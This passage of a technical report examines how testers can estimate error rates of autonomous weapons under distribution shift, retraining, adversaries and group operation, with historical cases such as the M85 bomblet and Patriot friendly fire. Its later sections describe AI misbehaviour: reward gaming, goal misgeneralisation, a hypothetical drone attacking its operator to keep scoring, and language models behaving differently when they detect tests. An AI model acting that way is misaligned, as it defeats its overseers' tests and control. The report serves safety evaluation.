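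Wars produce many such gaps. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a paper critical of these weapons, gives as examples surroundings that change during a conflict and armies that change their uniforms.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to tell apart 40 models of civilian vehicle in radar images from two simple scenes. The network correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images of those scenes, but only 22.8% in images of three more cluttered scenes, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

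The network had partly learned to recognise the ground around the vehicles. In a separate test, with the same scenes in the training and test images, Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on what was left. It still identified the missing vehicle 63.3% of the time. In new scenes the background was misleading, and a network given only the vehicles was correct 30.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for one given the whole image.

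The munition's accuracy might fall much less, because separating tanks from lorries is easier than naming one of 40 civilian models. But its developers could have the same problem without noticing. If most of their pictures of tanks came from one muddy training ground, the network may have learned to recognise mud. They can check this fairly easily by repeating Shaya's test with the tanks blanked out.

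### Why a confidence score isn't a probability

It would help if the munition's software could detect when it was likely to be wrong. Most classifiers produce a confidence score. The network calculates one number for each label, and a formula converts these numbers into positive shares that add up to 100%. The network outputs the label with the largest share, and that share is the confidence score.

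A network that classifies objects by dividing 100% among its labels is not necessarily right 90% of the time when it gives an answer 90% confidence. If the only labels are "tank", "lorry" and "tractor", it will divide 100% among those three even when shown a combine harvester. Training also tends to make networks overconfident, because it keeps rewarding a larger share for the correct label after the network has learned to choose it.

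Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers usually sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A perfectly calibrated system has an error of 0. One that is always 90% confident and right half the time has an error of 0.4.

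A score that is well calibrated in trials can be badly wrong in the field, even if the vehicles look the same. Suppose the developers test the munition on equal numbers of tanks and tractors, and 90% of the objects that score 90 are tanks. On a battlefield with 100 tractors for every tank, the objects with that score would include 100 tractors for every nine tanks, so only about 8% would be tanks. Engineers who know the ratio can correct for it because only the mix of objects has changed, but they can't make this correction for an object unlike anything in their data.

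### The Air Force's targeting test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then searched for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. If it gave every answer 90% confidence, its calibration error was 0.65.

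Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. That is probably correct, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which change caused the failure. The published account also omits how many images the test used and what counted as a right answer. Because this was an experiment, it can't show how often fielded systems fail in this way.

Shaya's radar experiments show that a change of angle alone can lower accuracy. When the nearest training images were taken at an angle 15° away from that of the test images, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

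In another experiment, most vehicles had training images at the test angle but a few did not, as might happen when an army has photographed its own tanks from every side and the enemy's from only one. At a 45° gap, the network recognised 9% of the vehicles without these images, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had them. It misidentified nearly 90% of the vehicles without these images as ones it had seen from that angle. Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications, but the reported results don't show how confident the network was.

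### Recent measurements of calibration

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the confidence of 16 image-recognition networks matched their accuracy, using four collections of mostly overhead images with artificial cloud added. On clear images the networks were right 84% of the time on average, with a calibration error of about 0.04. Under moderately heavy cloud they were right 34% of the time, and under the heaviest cloud 15%. Low accuracy is expected under thick cloud, but the networks also stayed overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.32 to 0.82 under the heaviest cloud.

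The usual remedies did little. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on a set of labelled images. Because those images were clear, it left the calibration error under cloud almost unchanged. Another remedy is to have the system give no answer when its confidence is low. As the cloud thickened, rejecting the least confident 10% of answers stopped improving accuracy, because the system was confident in many of its wrong answers. A more elaborate method roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

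These networks classified whole scenes, such as types of land use, and the cloud was synthetic, so the figures don't transfer directly to a munition looking for vehicles. Still, the failure resembles the one Simpson described.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested recalibration that accounts for how much each input resembles the calibration data. For systems that locate objects around a car, this consistently worked better under shift than standard recalibration. But better calibration doesn't restore accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which recalibration made a car detector's confidence scores more accurate in fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. For the munition, a more accurate confidence score would prevent some wrong attacks, but it would also mean missing more tanks.

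### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of possible labels, and guarantees how often the list includes the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the basic method. To get a 90% guarantee, engineers

1. collect perhaps 500 labelled pictures that the network has never seen;
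2. calculate, for each picture, 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label;
3. sort these values and take the 451st smallest as a limit;
4. list, for each new picture, every label for which 1 minus the confidence is no higher than the limit.

The list will include the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. This holds for any network, however bad, because a bad network produces long lists. The munition could then attack only when "armoured vehicle" is the sole label on the list.

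The guarantee is an average over all objects, so it can hold even if most of the munition's attacks are on civilians. If the munition met 990 civilian vehicles and ten tanks, its lists could be right for all ten tanks and 890 of the civilian vehicles, but give "armoured vehicle" as the only label for the other 100. The lists would be right 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but 100 of the munition's 110 attacks would be on civilians. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) warns against relying on single-label lists for this reason. In its tests on skin conditions, the lists met the overall target but included the correct label too rarely for melanoma, one of the most dangerous conditions.

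Engineers can calibrate separately on civilian vehicles. For the list to include "civilian" for 99.9% of them, the method needs at least 999 labelled civilian vehicles. But with 999, there is a 37% chance that the munition's actual error rate will be above 1 in 1,000. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than that, engineers need 2,995 vehicles, the same number as under the zero-failure rule.

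The guarantee also requires the calibration pictures and the new ones to come from the same distribution. When they don't, coverage can fall far below the target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models calibrated for 90% coverage, meaning the list should include the right answer 90% of the time. Four of the five met the target on patients from the original data. On patients from a different source, coverage was between 21% and 25%.

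A weighted version of the method can handle a new mix of familiar situations if engineers know how the mix has changed. For unfamiliar situations, they need new labelled data. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the guarantee for tissue images from new clinics by recalibrating on 1,000 of those images. To do the same, an army would have to correctly identify 1,000 vehicles near the front, and might have to start again when the front moved or the season changed.

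### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a detector that checks whether a picture resembles the training data, rather than relying on the network's confidence. A common kind compares the network's internal activity on the new picture with its activity on the training pictures. If the two are far apart, the detector raises an alarm and the munition would hold fire.

Engineers can set the alarm to go off for 5% of familiar pictures, for example, and that rate will hold as long as familiar pictures keep coming from the same distribution. They cannot guarantee what share of unfamiliar pictures the detector will catch, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything the munition has never seen. A tractor with a long boom may also produce internal activity very close to a tank's, which is why the network confuses them, and the detector would then find nothing unusual.

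Detecting a shift doesn't show how much it degrades a model's performance. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard measures detected a shift in all eight, but they didn't indicate which tasks would fail badly. Conformal coverage fell by 77 percentage points in one task and by 0.1 in another. The measures also compared whole datasets, whereas the munition has to decide about one vehicle.

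Computing time is also limited on a small aircraft. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested three open-source tools and found that they differed in what they detected and how long they took.

Simple measurements avoid some of these problems. Shaya suggests comparing the angle of each radar image with the nearest angle in the training data for each possible target, and passing the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. This check doesn't rely on the network's judgement, because the angle is always known. The munition could similarly be programmed not to attack from an angle or height outside its tested range, but it would still need a way to detect new paint or a new model of tractor.

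### What an enemy changes

Weather doesn't try to make the munition fail, but enemy troops do. In the weighted sum, P(s), the share of encounters in each situation, is then partly the enemy's choice. If the enemy controlled it entirely, the error rate would be

worst case = the highest P(b given s) among the situations the enemy can create

With the rates for open country and towns, this is 1%, not 0.1% or 0.62%. It rises to 100% if the enemy finds an arrangement of objects that fools the munition every time.

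A fault that causes one error in 10,000 ordinary encounters would barely affect the result of a trial. But once enemy troops learn what triggers the fault, they can cause the error every day until the army replaces the software. The error rate in the trial doesn't predict how often they will do this.

A small change to an object can sometimes fool a learned component. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which a small alteration to a speed-limit sign made a Tesla accelerate far beyond the real limit. The researchers could prepare and repeat the test as often as they liked, but an enemy would often have less control and less information about the software.

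The errors that become more common depend on the enemy's aims. Troops who want their tanks to survive will hide them or set out decoys, so the munition will miss more targets and waste more attacks. If they disguise tanks as lorries, the army using the munition may lower the score needed for an attack, and the munition will then hit more civilian lorries. An enemy might also try to provoke strikes on civilians to discredit the army.

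An army can look for such weaknesses before fielding by using a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to cause errors. Like a computer search for failures, a red team can show that a weakness exists but not how often it will cause errors in the field. Officials learn more from how much effort it took to find the weakness than from the share of attempts that succeeded. Finding nothing is only limited reassurance, because a real enemy may have years to try and can study captured munitions.

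To forecast how often attacks will succeed, officials also have to judge how likely the enemy is to find and exploit a weakness. This probability is a subjective judgment about people, and trials without an opponent can't replace it.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) mentions versions of conformal prediction designed to withstand deliberate changes to the input. Such mathematical worst-case guarantees typically cover only changes up to a set size, such as a slight alteration to every pixel, and a net thrown over a tank changes the picture far more than that.

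### When test results are more likely to hold

An army can avoid some shifts by limiting the conditions in which it uses the munition. If it can keep the munition to open country, the error rate returns to 0.05%. It can't control the weather, but it can restrict how the munition flies to control the angle of view. In Shaya's experiments, a network trained on a single angle was right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle.

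A change in the surroundings is also less likely to cause a mistake when the target is distinctive. A working radar transmitter or a large warship on the open sea resembles few civilian objects, although decoys can still imitate these targets.

Better training data might have prevented the Air Force's failure, and Simpson did not think the service should give up on such software. But Defense One points out that pictures of foreign missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, so developers increasingly use artificial ones. More varied images may not be enough by themselves. When Shaya spread a fixed number of training images over more angles, accuracy at new angles didn't improve. More images at every angle might have helped, but Shaya did not test this.

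Larger and newer models may stay better calibrated in the field. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under realistic shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. Models that started from a large, general-purpose network were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging the outputs of several models improved calibration further. Improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data, but that trade-off may be reasonable for a weapon.

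Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks, unlike older ones, were underconfident on photographs similar to their training data. On less similar photographs, the networks made more mistakes, but their confidence often matched their accuracy better, partly because their accuracy fell towards their low confidence. When the photographs were very different, standard recalibration could make this match worse. The pattern didn't carry over reliably to medical images.

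The results for overhead and radar images are less encouraging. Lehmann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images were no more accurate under shift than those pretrained on ordinary photographs, and were more overconfident. This is consistent with Roschewitz's finding, which compared pretrained networks with ones trained from scratch. Shaya found that a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than the ordinary network did. The networks that were best calibrated on clear images were often not the best calibrated under cloud, so an army choosing between networks for the munition would need to compare them in the conditions it expects to fight in.

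## Systems that change after testing or react to being tested

Most autonomous weapons change after testing, as do the situations they face. Engineers repair faults and retrain networks, and some future weapons may keep learning after an army fields them. A weapon directed by a language model may also behave differently during a test because the model detects signs that it is being tested.

### Forecasting from a record of repairs

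During development, engineers change the munition after almost every serious error, so testers rarely get a long run of encounters with one version. The Department of Defense testing guidebook recommends plotting failures across the whole programme and fitting a reliability growth curve, to predict when the system will be good enough. It leaves the choice of curve to the testers. A common one is the power law that Larry Crow developed for the US Army in the 1970s:

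N = λ × n^β

N is the expected number of errors in the first n encounters, and λ sets the scale. The current version's error rate is β × N/n. If β is below 1, errors are becoming rarer, and the current rate is lower than the programme's average, N/n, because the early versions were worse.

Suppose the testers count 10 wrong engagements in the first 2,000 encounters with civilian vehicles and 20 in the first 8,000. Errors doubled while encounters quadrupled, so β is 0.5.

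| Encounters so far | Wrong engagements so far | Average rate | Current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 800 |
| 12,500 (forecast) | 25 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |

The curve predicts that the munition will reach an error rate of 1 in 1,000 after another 4,500 encounters, if engineers keep improving it in the same way. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would take 1.25 million encounters in total. These forecasts are imprecise because a β of 0.7 would also fit the 20 errors reasonably well. With that β, the munition would need about 52,000 encounters to reach 1 in 1,000.

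The guidebook warns that most of these models don't account for changes in the environment. If the testers moved from a smoky range to a clear one halfway through, the curve would show an improvement even if nobody had fixed anything.

### When retraining brings errors back

A growth curve gives a reasonable forecast if each fix removes one cause of error and changes nothing else, which is often roughly true of modular software. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* points out that updating one component may affect only some of the paths a program can take through its code, so engineers don't have to measure the other paths again.

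A neural network generally has no separate paths of this kind. It uses the same parameters to score tractors and tanks, so retraining it on 500 new pictures of tractors can shift its scores for every other vehicle. Even retraining it on the old pictures can change its scores. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled weapons, tells testers to allow for the possibility that repeated training runs on the same data will produce different models.

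*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) compared how old and new image-recognition networks classified the same pictures. New networks that made fewer errors overall still misclassified some pictures that the old ones had classified correctly, typically a few per cent of the total. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of the language model GPT-4 released three months apart. The later version was better at questions that require combining several facts, but its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%.

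Suppose the munition's old network wrongly attacks 10 of 10,000 recorded civilian vehicles. The new network corrects eight of those errors but makes three new ones, so it wrongly attacks five. The error rate has halved, but operators who had learned to avoid the old network's weaknesses don't know about the three new errors, one of which might be an attack on a school bus.

### How much old evidence still counts

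Testers can't count the old version's trials as trials of the new one, but ignoring them would waste evidence, especially if the army retrains the network every year. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes the past failures of similar software among the evidence that a Bayesian assessment can use. It is hard to decide how much weight to give those failures.

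Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* that using beliefs about the old version of a system as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the assessors are certain that the new version is better. This prior may seem cautious because it assumes that the new version is no better than the old one.

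Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the old network's error rate is 1 in 10,000, and think there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. They apply these beliefs to the new network and then see it handle 500 encounters without an error. The chance that the new network's error rate is 1 in 100 falls to 0.08%, because a network with that rate would almost never get through 500 encounters without an error.

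But retraining might have improved a bad network from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. Such a network would still exceed the limit of 1 in 1,000, but it would be harder to catch because it would pass the test 37% of the time. If the engineers assume that any bad network improved in this way, the chance that the new one exceeds the limit is about 4%, some 50 times as high as without this assumption.

Testers can reuse old trials by running the recorded pictures through the new network, which costs very little. This works only if the developers didn't train the new network on those pictures. The Department of Defense manual requires test data that has nothing in common with the training data and that the developers never see. Recordings can't replace every flight, because a network that scores vehicles differently may steer the munition differently, and the camera will then capture views that no earlier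 flight recorded.

The manual also requires test plans to state when and how often developers train a model, which earlier tests they must repeat afterwards, and how any changes in performance relate to previous results. Testers must support going back to an earlier version if a new one causes problems, which is a useful safeguard because the earlier version has the longer record.

It is less clear whether retraining a network counts as a substantial change, which would require a new senior review under the Department of Defense directive. A developer could argue that the retrained network is the same algorithm with different numbers, although those numbers determine what the munition attacks.

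Better records would help engineers judge how much an update changed. The Arms Control Association reports that a draft defence bill, which a Senate committee finished in June 2026, would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Engineers could use it to see whether an error they had fixed came back. The bill would also make the operational test office responsible for checking autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

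### Learning that continues in the field

A weapon that uses online learning can change between flights, so the guidebook describes test results as only a "snapshot" of its performance. It says the technique is not yet widespread. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but the vehicle might now avoid a dirt road it needs.

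The guidebook describes two ways performance can decline. The system may drift away from what its users need in some conditions, or it may lose nearly all of what it originally learned in training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Performance in rare situations is especially vulnerable. A drone that spends six months over empty farmland gets no practice at recognising ambulances, and adjustments that suit farmland may spoil the settings it uses to recognise them.

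A weapon also needs feedback to learn, and feedback is scarce in war. If a reusable drone attacks a tractor and nobody marks the strike as a mistake, the drone may treat it as a success and become more likely to attack tractors. When drones learn separately, they come to behave differently, so testing one reveals little about the others. Sharing what they learn can spread one drone's mistake to all of them.

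Officials could approve the learning process instead of a particular version of the network. Engineers might put 59 copies through different simulated campaigns and test each copy at the end. If all 59 were still within the limit, the testers could be 95% confident that at least 95% of such campaigns would leave a copy within the limit. At 2,995 clean encounters per copy, this would take about 177,000 encounters, so it is practical only in simulation. The result would apply only to the kinds of campaign that the engineers had simulated.

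It would be easier to limit what learning can change. Suppose the tested network stays frozen and the learning component can cancel an attack but never start one. In any given situation, the munition then can't attack more civilian vehicles than the frozen network would have attacked alone, and at worst it misses more tanks. The engineers would also have to stop the learning component from changing the search route, since a new route could take the munition into more dangerous situations.

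Current policies allow online learning. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which the guidebook says 58 countries have endorsed, asks states to ensure that self-learning systems keep their critical safety features, for example by monitoring them. Russia and China have not endorsed it. The American directive's rule on retesting after changes is hard to apply to a weapon that changes on every flight. The guidebook also points out that an enemy may learn to exploit a weapon that never adapts.

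### Weapons trained by reward

The munition's network learned from labelled pictures. An army might also use reinforcement learning to train the munition to search an area or approach a target. In this method, a program tries different actions, usually in a simulation, and gets a numerical reward that depends on the results. Training makes the rewarded actions more common, but the munition could earn a high reward by doing something the designers didn't want.

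In reward gaming, a system gets the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei of OpenAI describe training a program to play a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race, but the program's average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

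In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

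Ordinary tests can miss both problems. The boat would have looked better than a human player if testers had used the game's own score, and the other program would have looked nearly perfect if they had left the coin at the end of the level. Testers of a weapon therefore need to record what it hits, and to separate things that always occurred together in training. For example, if every armoured vehicle in the munition's simulation drove in a column, they should test the munition on a column of lorries carrying refugees.

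The best-known story about reward gaming in a weapon is hypothetical. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recounts how newspapers reported in June 2023 that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. According to the reports, the drone got points for destroying air defences and attacked the operator for blocking some of its strikes. When its instructions ruled out attacking the operator, it destroyed the control tower. The Air Force denied that any such simulation took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who had told the story, then said it was a thought experiment, though he still called the outcome plausible.

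Wood argues that even a real result of this kind would have been a reason to fix the drone rather than abandon it, because testing exists to find such behaviour. He adds that if bad results always cause a public outcry, developers will be tempted to hide them. Hiding them would also make the weapon look safer than it is.

Colijn and Podar are more pessimistic about testing, and argue that systems may still find loopholes that nobody anticipated. They imagine a weapon that is given the task of reducing the sound of gunfire and attacks construction sites and fireworks. The scenario is invented, like Hamilton's, so engineers can use it to list dangerous behaviours but not to estimate how likely they are. The Department of Defense manual doesn't help with that estimate either, because it excludes reinforcement learning until procedures for testing it mature.

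### Weapons directed by language models

The manual excludes generative AI, including language models, for the same reason. Companies are already proposing military uses for these models. Just Security reports that Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step actions, and says it isn't clear where these systems would fit in the Pentagon's definitions of autonomy.

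Language models can sometimes recognise a test, for example because the scenario looks artificial. Colijn and Podar warn that an AI system may do what its developers want under supervision and behave differently in use. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in the field.

Suppose a model directing a weapon attacks 1% of civilian vehicles in encounters it classifies as real, and none in encounters it classifies as tests. If it classifies 96% of test encounters and 10% of real ones as tests, its error rate is 0.04% in testing and 0.9% in the field, more than 20 times as high. It would classify only about 120 of 2,995 test encounters as real. If it made no errors in those 120, testers could only put an upper bound of about 2.5% on its error rate in encounters it classifies as real.

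A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. To find out, testers would have to compare its behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. They could also make the tests more realistic by replaying recorded missions.

Test awareness would matter for a language model that chose targets or gave orders to other weapons, but the invented munition doesn't have this problem because its network only turns pictures into scores.

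Such a model may also answer the same question differently on different tries. A score from a single try doesn't show whether the model always fails the same questions or could fail any of them at random.

Suppose two models each get 97% of answers right on a single try. The first always fails the same 3% of questions, so it gets the rest right however often testers ask. The second fails at random on 3% of tries, so if testers ask each question ten times, it will get all ten answers right on only about 74% of questions. Asking a model the same question again would catch many of the second model's errors but none of the first's, so testers need to repeat encounters to know whether that safeguard would work.

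Repeating an identical picture would tell testers nothing new about the munition's frozen network, so they should vary the angle and light slightly instead.

### Groups of weapons

Armies also plan to use autonomous weapons in groups. Just Security reports that Anduril describes teams of cheap drones that coordinate with each other under one operator. Testing each drone separately doesn't show how the team will behave.

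A fault in the way weapons interact appears only when at least two of them are operating, unlike a flaw that every copy shares. Wood describes six F-22 fighters that lost their navigation, fuel systems and some communications in 2007 when they crossed the international date line together. Testers could have found that shared flaw by sending one aircraft across the line.

The biologist Michael Eisen documented a harmless example from 2011 involving two booksellers' pricing programs. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Either rule would have worked well against a seller with a fixed price. Together they raised the price by about 27% each round, until a book about flies was listed for more than $23 million.

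Munitions that share information could multiply errors in a similar way. Suppose each munition reports what it is attacking, and its neighbours then lower the score they need to attack something nearby. If one mistaken attack leads to R further mistakes on average, and each of those leads to R more, the expected total in a large group is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1

If each neighbour has a 10% chance of following a mistake, a mistake by a munition with five neighbours causes an average of 0.5 further mistakes (R = 0.5), and each original mistake leads to an average of two wrong attacks in total. With nine neighbours, R is 0.9 and the total is ten. With ten or more, mistakes can keep spreading until the group runs out of munitions or targets. Trials of single munitions would measure how often the first mistake happens but not R, and a trial with five neighbours would badly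 underestimate the harm with nine.

Testers therefore need to fly groups of the size that commanders will use, or simulate them with the real software. The results may not apply if the army later adds more munitions or another type of drone to the network. Just Security notes that such networks could strain policies written for individual weapon systems. An army can test its own weapons together, but it usually can't get the enemy's current software, so the two sides' weapons may react to each other for the first time in combat.

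## How earlier estimates compared with the field record

An army could judge how far to trust its estimates by comparing earlier ones with what happened when the weapons were used. Few such comparisons are public, because they require a figure from before the war and a careful count afterwards. One of the best is of the M85, an Israeli artillery bomblet with a mechanical fuze and no software.

### A bomblet that failed about ten times as often as in tests

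An artillery shell ejects 49 M85 bomblets several hundred metres above the target. Each should explode when it hits the ground, and if it doesn't, a self-destruct device should set it off a few seconds later. A bomblet that still doesn't explode is a dud, and it can kill a farmer long after the war. Duds are easy to define and count, so the dud rate should be much easier to estimate than the rate at which a munition mistakes tractors for tanks.

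When the British army fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, its commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. A Norwegian expert who helped clear the area recalled two to four duds per shell, or 4% to 8%, but nobody kept systematic records. Norwegian testers then fired 9,408 M85s in 2006 and found 104 duds. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared this result with three sites in southern Lebanon where Israel had used the bomblet that year:

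| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test range | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Lebanon, site 1 | 196 | 19 | 10% |
| Lebanon, site 2 | 147 | 17 | 12% |
| Lebanon, site 3 | 49 | 6 | 12% |

Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers worked out the number of bomblets from the shell parts they found, which came from about eight shells. For 42 duds to fit the test rate, Israel would have had to fire nearly 80 shells at these sites.

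The choice of sites is a bigger problem, because clearance teams reported places where they had found duds, so shells that left none were less likely to be in the sample. If bomblets fail independently at the test rate, 58% of shells would leave no duds, but only about 1 in 60,000 would leave six or more, as the single shell at site 3 did. A quick search of another site by a different organisation suggested a rate of 1.5% to 3%, though the searchers expected to find more duds. The average for the whole war may therefore have been below 10%, but 1% seems implausible.

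The researchers also left out shells that failed to open properly, although duds from those shells could still injure a farmer. Three such shells left 43 duds among their 147 bomblets.

Norwegian People's Aid, the demining organisation that published the study, rejects claims that any bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. Results for one type, the M85, cannot establish this for all bomblets, but they lend it some support because the M85 was widely considered the best available.

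### Why the tests missed the problem

The Norwegian testers fired at flat, hard gravel, which sets off an impact fuze reliably. Soft ground or thick vegetation can cushion the fall, and a steep slope can leave a bomblet too little height to arm itself. Explosive parts also degrade with age, and tired gun crews make mistakes. In 2004 the Norwegian government nevertheless announced a 1% limit on duds on any terrain.

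These explanations account for less of the gap than one might expect. The ground in Lebanon was mostly hard, the weather was good and the Israeli crews were under little stress. The bomblets dated from 1990, but King and colleagues doubt that the weapons' age made much difference.

The size of the propellant charge may have mattered more, because a larger charge makes the shell spin faster, which can damage the bomblets as they leave it. In Norway, the failure rate rose to 1.47% at the highest charge the guns could use, and some Israeli guns can use a higher charge.

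The tests also provided very little evidence about the self-destruct device. It matters only when a bomblet has armed and hit the ground without exploding, which happened 35 times in 9,408 trials. The device worked in 26 of those cases, so its true success rate could reasonably have been anywhere from 57% to 88%.

The device is not independent of the main fuze either, because both use the same detonator and neither works unless the bomblet has armed. A bad detonator therefore disables both, much as a jammer could disable both the geographic check and the abort command in the invented munition's fault tree.

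In Norway only 9 of the 104 duds had armed, whereas in Lebanon about half had. If about half of the duds at the three sites had armed, then about 5% of the bomblets there armed but failed to explode, which is the failure the self-destruct device was meant to prevent. The rate in the tests was 0.1%, about 50 times lower. King and colleagues suspect that some of these duds had faulty explosive parts.

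Some sources quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of only 0.06% for the M85. Norwegian People's Aid uses an example to explain how such definitions work. When 350 of 5,000 bomblets are duds, the failure rate is 7%, but if only 35 of those duds are armed, the "dangerous dud rate" is 0.7%. The other 315 are still dangerous, because rough handling can arm and detonate them.

The M85 is a strong warning for more complicated weapons because its testers had a large sample and no enemy was trying to fool the fuze. The comparison is less direct for recognition errors, since spin and age can damage a fuze but don't change the parameters of a frozen network. The munition's errors in recognising tractors would have other causes.

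### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. A Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado's flight path met the computer's criteria, which were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's electronic query. The battery's crew fired because they had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

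The ministry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters. The crew launched the missile, so this was not an autonomous engagement as the American directive defines the term. It is unclear how much of a check the crew could provide. The ministry says they had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) says they had less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, calls the operating protocol "largely automatic".

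In the second case, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley calculates that 2 of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board points out that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights among about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to make a mistake. Two errors in two million chances would be a rate of one in a million. Both figures can be right, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

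Testers would have needed about three million clean encounters to support a rate below one in a million, so they could not have estimated the rate by counting shootdowns in trials. But they did have warnings. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying objects, and the Defense Science Board says the identification system had performed poorly in many exercises. The developers assumed operators would compensate for the classification errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

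Scharre distinguishes failures that people can anticipate, and so allow for, from those they can't. Misclassification was clearly a failure people could anticipate. Engineers could have included it in a fault tree and still got the wrong answer by overrating the crew as a safeguard or by missing a shared cause. The communications equipment for the battery that shot down the Tornado was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The British inquiry thought this might also have made it harder for them to receive the codes for a second identification mode.

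Earlier estimates may have left out other causes entirely. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and investigators found that some power failures gave no cockpit warning. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* suggests that two Patriot radars tracking the same object could have created a false missile track. If so, trials with one radar would not have revealed the problem, but Postol calls this explanation a guess.

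The problem persisted after the accident investigations. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Poor training of the test crews made the results harder to interpret.

### Drones and drone boats since 2025

Recent loitering munitions are closer to the invented one, but most published figures are for hits on intended targets. The best-documented example is probably the HX-2, made by the German company Helsing. Its software can find a target and steer towards it, but a pilot confirms the target first (DW, *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026), so the HX-2 is semi-autonomous when used this way.

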